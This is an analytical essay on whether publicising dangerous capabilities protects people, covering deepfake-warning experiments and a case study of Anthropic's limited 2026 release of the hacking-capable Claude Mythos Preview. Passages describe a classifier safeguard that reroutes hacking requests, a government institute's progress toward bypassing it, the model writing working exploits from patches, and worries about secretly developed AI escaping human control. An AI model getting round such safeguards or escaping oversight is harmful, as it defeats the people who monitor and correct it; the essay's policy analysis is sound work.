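In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed about 1,080 British adults five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only real videos, and another saw four real videos and one high-quality deepfake without any warning. In the first group, 34.1% said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% in the second, so the deepfake made no measurable difference.

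A third group learned what deepfakes were and that at least one of the five videos was fake. Only 21.6% picked just the deepfake, about the share expected if everyone had chosen one video at random. Another 45% picked more than one video, so they wrongly marked at least one real video as fake.

General warnings can have the same effect on real videos. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments run in 2020. In one, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of the actor and half saw a deepfake. For half of each group, a notice above the video warned that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

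Viewers then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. It made people more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

The other experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

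These results show only the immediate effect of one alarming notice. It appeared directly above the video, so some people may have taken it as a hint about that video. Ternovski and colleagues cautioned that other ways of informing people might not cause the same distrust, and some evidence supports this. A researcher writing in the Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria in which well-timed lessons about fraud increased trust in digital financial services.

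### The liar's dividend

Distrust of real recordings helps people with something to hide. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend in a 2019 article on deepfakes. A guilty person who calls a real recording fake may only need to raise enough doubt, without proving the claim. Publicity about deepfakes therefore helps liars as well as people who are telling the truth, like the school principal in Baltimore.

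Honest people can make the same mistake. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake that showed high-school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no sign that anyone had altered the video, and the officer who made the arrest admitted relying on his "naked eye". Knowing that deepfakes existed led him to accuse her of making one.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians. Those who made the false claim gained support, including from voters of other parties. According to Williamson's research summary, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the claim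 also worked better than apologising or staying silent. But it largely failed when the evidence was a video, and a fact-check could wipe out the benefit. The claim didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

These experiments varied what the politician said but did not vary what voters knew about AI. The lie worked best against written reports, which politicians could call false long before deepfakes. The study is good evidence that the tactic works, but not that publicity about AI makes it more effective.

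Politicians' denials failed against video, which seems to conflict with Ternovski and colleagues' finding that a warning made people doubt a real video. People may trust a neutral notice more because a politician accused of wrongdoing has a strong motive to call a video fake. If so, official warnings about deepfakes could discredit real evidence more than a guilty politician's denial would.

### Spotting, checking and doubting

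A warning can help people spot a fake, persuade them to check a request in another way, or make them doubt everything. The experiments on voices and videos give little reason to expect warnings to help much with spotting fakes, and they show that a badly designed warning can produce general doubt. They hardly test whether warnings lead people to check requests, though a call to the real person exposed the frauds against the British energy company and Arup.

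The protection that checking gives depends on three things, which multiply together:

e = chance of remembering to check × chance of checking under pressure × chance that the check works

In an invented example, a grandmother remembers to call back half the time, makes the call 60% of the times she remembers, and reaches her grandson on 90% of those calls, so e is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.27. A company that requires a call-back for every large payment can raise the first two numbers close to 1, which brings e close to 0.9. The example illustrates why a rule can protect people much better than a warning about the same trick.

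The evidence on checking is indirect. Spar Nord sent customers a message telling them to hang up and ring the bank, but it had no detectable effect. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, people who engaged with a scammer were more likely to lose money if they had not discussed the offer with anyone. This could mean that talking helps, or that lonely people are easier to cheat for other reasons.

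Bank tellers and shop cashiers sometimes check for scams. Among people in the survey who had engaged with a scammer, 20% said that a company or agency had tried to stop the scam. Of those people, 51% kept their money, compared with about 57% of everyone who engaged. But tellers usually step in when a customer is about to pay, and those customers are more likely to lose money, so we can't tell from these figures how much the tellers helped.

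### Plausible values of e

The following ranges are judgements based on these studies. The ranges for scams and phishing use clicks and stated interest to estimate how many people would become victims, and these measures are only a rough guide.

| Harm | Situation | Plausible e |
|---|---|---|
| Scams that need the victim to pay | Soon after a clear warning | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Scams that need the victim to pay | Months later, with reminders | About 0.1, perhaps more with constant news coverage |
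| Scams that need the victim to pay | Months later, without reminders | 0 to 0.1 |
| Phishing | Extra training for staff who already know about it | 0 to 0.1 |
| Fake political videos | Immediately after a warning | 0.15 to 0.4, with a similar loss of belief in real videos |
| Sexual fakes and damage to reputation | Viewers know that fakes exist | 0 to 0.2 |

The range for political videos comes from the deepfake of the essential-oils politician. After the warning, the share of viewers who did not call it a deepfake fell from 76% to 65%, a relative drop of about 15%. The share who positively thought it was *not* a deepfake fell by 41%.

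No experiment here measured how awareness affects the harm from sexual deepfakes, so that range is the least certain. The range is low mainly because these images hurt people even when nobody believes them. Similarly, PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

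These values are lower than the 0.80 assumed for e in the invented phone scam. If 60% of targets know about the trick and e is 0.80, publicity could nearly double the number of attacks without doing net harm. The limit falls to a 32% increase if e is 0.4, and to 6% if e is 0.1. The argument for publicity as a way of warning individuals is therefore much weaker than Zhang supposed, unless the publicity attracts few new attackers or leads banks and families to adopt lasting habits.

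### What nobody has tested

None of these studies set out to test a capability its subjects had never heard of, which is the situation that matters most for capability obscurity. Investment fraud and phishing are old, and the cloned-voice experiments took place after years of news about voice cloning.

The Tom Cruise experiment came closest to testing this, because only about 36% of its participants had heard of deepfakes. Those who had were more likely to say that something looked odd, but they said so whether or not a fake was present. When the researchers warned people, those who already knew about deepfakes did no better than those who had just learned of them. This suggests that knowing about a new kind of fake does little to help people spot it. But the participants had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether knowing about deepfakes would have led them to check a request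 for money.

The first news of a capability could protect people more than these estimates suggest. A mother who doesn't know that voices can be cloned has no reason to check whether a caller who sounds like her son is really him. One article could change that, while an eighth phishing lesson changes very little. The news could also protect people less than estimated, because many who have never heard of voice cloning already know to be careful when a caller wants money urgently.

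A large bank could test whether warnings protect people by telling a random half of its customers about a new kind of fraud a month before telling the rest. If one customer in 1,000 would normally fall for it in that month, the bank would need about 80,000 customers in each half to have a good chance of detecting a 40% reduction, and about 1.5 million in each half to detect a 10% reduction. Delaying the warning for half of its customers by a month would still leave fewer of them uninformed, and for less time, than a quiet release does.

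## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a small release announced to everyone

The experiments on warnings mostly tested tricks that people already knew about. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a capability that was new to nearly everyone outside computer security. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model and described its abilities publicly. OpenAI had taken much the same approach with GPT-2 in 2019, but GPT-2 was too weak to show whether the approach worked.

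### From internal use to a public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had never done this for an earlier model.

The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft announcement that described the model as far ahead of any other in "cyber capabilities" and warned that similar models would follow. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that a few customers were already testing it. People had been using it for 30 days before the public heard of it.

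| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use begins | Anthropic's staff |
| 26 March | A leak reveals the model | Staff and a few early customers |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds partners | About 200 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, the first public model of this class | Everyone, with safeguards |
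| 12 June | The US government bans foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, for those two models |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces Fable 5's return | Everyone, with safeguards |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a verification programme with three tiers | Vetted security workers, with fewer safeguards |

The April announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before other companies built similar models, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and offered it only to vetted users (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*,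 2026).

The June expansion brought in about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) dates the general release to 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. The public got Fable 5, and Anthropic's partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards on hacking. When a Fable 5 user asks for help related to cyberattacks, a separate AI system detects the request and passes it to a weaker model. In Anthropic's tests, this stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a general method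 of bypassing them during a short trial.

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for all users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among security companies, which had just begun to rely on the models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by the end of the month.

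Since October, people who defend computer systems have been able to apply for three tiers of access. The lowest is open to individuals, such as volunteers who maintain free software. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, with up to 75 users each. The highest tier allows up to 25 users per organisation and covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

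### Publicising the capability without exposing the flaws

The best evidence of what Mythos Preview could do was the list of flaws it had found, but publishing that list would have helped attackers. More than 99% of the flaws were unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, according to its technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The company kept their details private, following the software industry's usual 90-day disclosure convention.

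It described a few patched flaws in full. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. Another was a 16-year-old counting mistake in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If somebody builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one real slice gets that number, so the program treats an empty space as part of the picture and crashes. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

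Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. Over several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test used a simplified copy of part of Firefox without some of the browser's defences, so the count doesn't show how many attacks would work on an ordinary person's computer. But defenders could still learn from the comparison that writing attacks, which had been much harder for AI models than finding flaws, was no longer a serious obstacle.

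Anthropic published hashes for some of the unpatched flaws. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a document of any length. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically recover the document from its hash or write a second document with the same hash.

Suppose Anthropic publishes the hash of a report about a flaw, then publishes the report itself four months later, in August. Anyone can run the report through the same formula and compare the result with the hash from April. If the two match, Anthropic already had the report in April and hasn't changed it since.

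Until the report appears, its hash proves almost nothing, because the file behind it could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Even a report that matches its hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that the model found it without help, so other people still have to test those claims. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw.

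Anthropic later put its hashes in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. It adds the severity to an entry once the maintainer (the person or group responsible for the software) has the report, and the program's name once the waiting period ends (Anthropic, 2026). Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly delete its mistakes.

The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be months earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public. The hash proves only that the report existed by that later day. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that the ledger was not updated from 22 May until late summer, when Anthropic added many earlier findings at once.

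### Ten thousand serious flaws and few patches

Anthropic published its first totals on 22 May in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about six weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

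The partners were mostly fixing their own software. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 serious flaws in them. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

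The model could find flaws much faster than people could verify and fix them. For each one, a security specialist had to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it was, check whether someone had already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer then had to write a fix that didn't break anything else, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers already had large numbers of worthless bug reports that other people had generated with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

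Mythos Preview could also turn a patch into an attack on people who hadn't installed it yet. The model wrote working attacks without further human help when given only a flaw's public reference number and the corrected code. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of one complicated attack at under $2,000 and the time at less than a day, compared with the days or weeks a skilled researcher would usually have needed. They therefore advised companies to install updates faster, and automatically where possible.

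Anthropic expected many more patches after May, since most of the 90-day waiting periods had barely begun. Its November figures allow a rough check of this. Because they cover flaws of every severity, they are best compared with the May totals for all severities reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
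| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws waiting for a patch tripled, even though the share that had been patched doubled. The early date can no longer explain the backlog, because even the 135-day limit had passed for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those first 1,596 reported flaws, 61% of those flaws would still have had no known fix.

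The actual situation is probably somewhat better. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. The November total includes flaws that other Claude models found. Still, maintainers had answered 3,635 reports and patched fewer than a fifth of that number.

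This backlog matters more to the question of secrecy than the number of discoveries does. Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders time before attackers could get similar models, but open-source defenders spent much of it writing and reading reports. Companies with paid programmers did better. Anthropic's customers used Claude Security, a product that ran on a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

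### What the announcement did for people without access

Financial authorities reacted within weeks. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". That month Reuters reported that European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors would ask banks how well prepared they were. In the week of 25 May the ECB called the banks in to discuss the risk, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*. Banks and their regulators had reacted much more slowly to voice cloning, after losses had already occurred.

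Knowing about the model did not give British banks access to it. On 16 April an Anthropic executive expected British financial institutions to have access within a week (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). In late May, Bailey said they still could not use it to test their systems (iTnews, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*). He thought Anthropic was willing to provide access and that the delay was "somewhat caught up" with the US administration. In mid-July only a few banks in Britain had access, mainly the local branches of American ones, and the large British lenders had no date for getting it (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*).

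The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said in May that the bank was studying how to defend against attacks made with Mythos but was at a disadvantage without the model. Her colleague Frank Elderson told banks that lack of access was no excuse for waiting and made it more urgent to act. He wanted them to fix even minor flaws quickly rather than wait for the next scheduled update. Large American banks were already working through weaknesses that Mythos had found in their systems.

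Elderson's advice was sensible, and a bank could follow it without Mythos. Carlini and colleagues also urged organisations to start searching their code with public models, which could already find serious flaws almost everywhere. But a bank that doesn't know which of its systems are flawed must improve all of them, while a partner can start with the ones Mythos has broken into. Nobody has published figures on how many organisations without access changed what they did, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

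A clearer benefit of the announcement is that excluded institutions knew what they were missing and could ask for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying for access before the June expansion. Alameda's council could not object to its own officers' use of Clearview AI because it had never heard of the accounts, whereas with Mythos a central banker could complain on television that the wrong institutions had the tool. Bailey also argued that protecting each country's own banks was not enough, because banks are so closely connected that an attack on one can spread abroad.

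As with Project Zero's notices, the public could do little with the news except install updates. Almost all of the announcement's defensive value therefore came from people who write software or run computer systems. Those people follow security news, so it probably reached a far larger share of its intended audience than a warning about phone scams does.

### Whether outsiders could judge the claims

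A public warning is most useful if people can tell how seriously to take it. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, on Schneier on Security, compares the evidence in the announcement to a "highlight reel" of successes. The announcement described thousands of flaws but not how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Similar models tend to find nearly every real flaw but also report plausible, nonexistent ones in correct code. A tool that reports a thousand false flaws for each real one still needs many experts to check its work.

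The only relevant figure Anthropic gave at first was that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed. The May update reported that 90.6% of the reviewed serious findings were real flaws, which is more informative. By November, 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed findings of all severities had proved real. But Anthropic chose and paid the firms that did most of the reviewing, and it has the model discard doubtful findings before any person sees them. The figures show that the reports were mostly sound, but not how many false alarms the model produced in total.

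The essay also points out that language models do best on software that resembles their training code, such as popular browsers. An attacker who knows hospital equipment or factory controls well could use a model like Mythos to find weaknesses that Anthropic's engineers would not know how to look for. Fifty large companies can't supply that expertise, so the essay calls for independent audits and funded access for academic researchers, without asking Anthropic to give the model to everyone.

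The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anybody could use. If attackers could already find such flaws, Anthropic was withholding less from them than its announcement implied. This higher "counterfactual possession", in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, would weaken the case for restricting the model and strengthen the case for warning people.

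However, finding a flaw again is easier than finding it first, because the second searcher knows that it exists and roughly where it is. The larger difference between Mythos Preview and the public models was in writing attacks, as the Firefox comparison showed. In support of this, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks.

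Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* was harsher. It called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not examine. The denial is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's and the British institute's results. The complaint about trust was fair in May, but by November anyone could check many of the completed cases, because the ledger listed the programs and flaws involved. That evidence came too late for central banks, which had to decide in April how worried to be.

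### Whether the announcement recruited attackers

Bostrom warned that secrets have an allure, and the announcement may have attracted attackers. Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview the day it was announced. Nobody has published a count of people who took up hacking because of the news, and the unauthorised access doesn't mean that many more did.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as CyberScoop described in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to commercial models. Their methods were old, but AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the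 attacks it had seen.

On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). In the spring, three industry groups had concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" for a while by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them (CyberScoop).

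The timing of the rise and the British agency's explanation give little support for blaming the April announcement. The rise began about five months after it. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, attackers had used a smaller share of exploited flaws by the day of publication than in 2025. The agency attributed the rise to cheaper tools and easier access, which help people who already want to attack and would have become available whether or not Anthropic had described Mythos.

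Many attackers also knew about AI before April. Anthropic had already caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, and in February OpenAI had publicly rated one of its models as highly capable at hacking. Part of the rise may instead reflect better detection, since defenders who have heard about AI attacks may recognise and report more of them. Or the publicity may have contributed through the cause the agency named, by increasing demand for illegally resold accounts. The public figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

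It is unknown how many attacks the announcement caused, but if it caused few, a small improvement in security would offset them. Suppose attacks rose from 100 a week to 200, and the announcement caused 10 of the extra 100. It would still have reduced the number of successful attacks if the security work it prompted cut the success rate by more than 5%. If it caused 50 of them, the success rate would have to fall by more than 25%. A 5% cut seems achievable for organisations that improved their security after April, but a 25% cut would be difficult for open-source projects with a growing backlog of unpatched flaws.

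### The gap between internal and public models

While a company keeps a model from the public, its staff still use it. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public could use a comparable model, and the public version came without the hacking ability. Some researchers think this gap in access will eventually be more dangerous than misuse by outsiders.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a post arguing against delaying public deployment. The group accepts that delay helps against misuse in the near term, but considers its effect unclear in the medium term and probably harmful in the long term.

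The near-term judgement fits Project Glasswing, because Anthropic admitted in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. An immediate release would have let anyone use the model to search for flaws that almost nobody had patched. The medium term is harder to judge. Once rivals have similar models, one company's restraint protects people less, but defenders without access still miss out on practice with the model.

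The long-term concern is that companies will use their best models to build better ones. If the public is three months behind a company and the company's research becomes three times as fast, the same three months will contain as much progress as nine did before. Outsiders would be debating one model while the company worked with a far stronger one. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a fictional company says it is withholding its new model out of responsibility but mainly wants to use it for its own research.

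There is no good evidence that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model had not dramatically sped up the company's research, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. The company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. But Anthropic's latest full risk report discussed no model stronger than Opus 4.6, so for the first six weeks that staff used Mythos Preview internally, the public had no assessment of its risks.

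Kokotajlo made a separate argument against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means here a system as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. He argues that if a company builds one in secret, only a few people inside it can look for signs that the system is escaping human control, and outside experts can't point out what they miss. A small group of executives and officials would also gain enormous power before the public or most politicians knew about the system.

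Defenders of secrecy reply that openness can make the race between developers more dangerous. A company that reveals a breakthrough shows rivals what is possible and spies what to steal, and a less careful developer may catch up sooner. This argument is stronger against disclosing research methods than against disclosing capabilities. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could write attacks without explaining how to train such a model. Rivals may still have worked harder once they knew it was possible, but Anthropic expected them to reach the same capability within a year anyway.

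Another reply is that the public can learn about a model without being able to use it. An announced limited release answers much of Kokotajlo's argument, since outsiders know the model exists and governments can test it. His complaint best fits the 30 days before the leak. The AI Futures Project's objection to delay applies until the public release, because an announcement contains only what the developer has noticed and is willing to publish. After that release, thousands of users will try things the developer's testers did not think of.

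Fable 5 shows that a public release may not settle this either. People could see how well it programmed, but its safeguards kept them from testing the ability that had worried central banks. Ordinary users can provide evidence about most abilities, but outside testers with special access will probably have to provide it for the most dangerous ones. They can do this only if the developer tells them about a model early enough.

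### What California requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. The law does not cover models trained with less computation, however capable they are.

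A covered developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so these duties apply regardless of the number of customers. They don't apply if the third party has the model mainly to help develop or evaluate it, which probably describes the customers who were testing Mythos Preview in March.

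The law therefore forbids a completely quiet release of such a model to paying customers. It allows much more secrecy about internal use:

- A large developer must publish a general description of how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

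Neither duty requires a company to tell the public that a particular internal model exists. If Anthropic had let only its staff use Mythos Preview, it could have complied with SB 53 without announcing the model.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so the risk of criminals using a model as a tool for ordinary break-ins may not qualify. Developers can also remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish. A company could follow the law and still release a model that imitates voices unusually well without warning banks.
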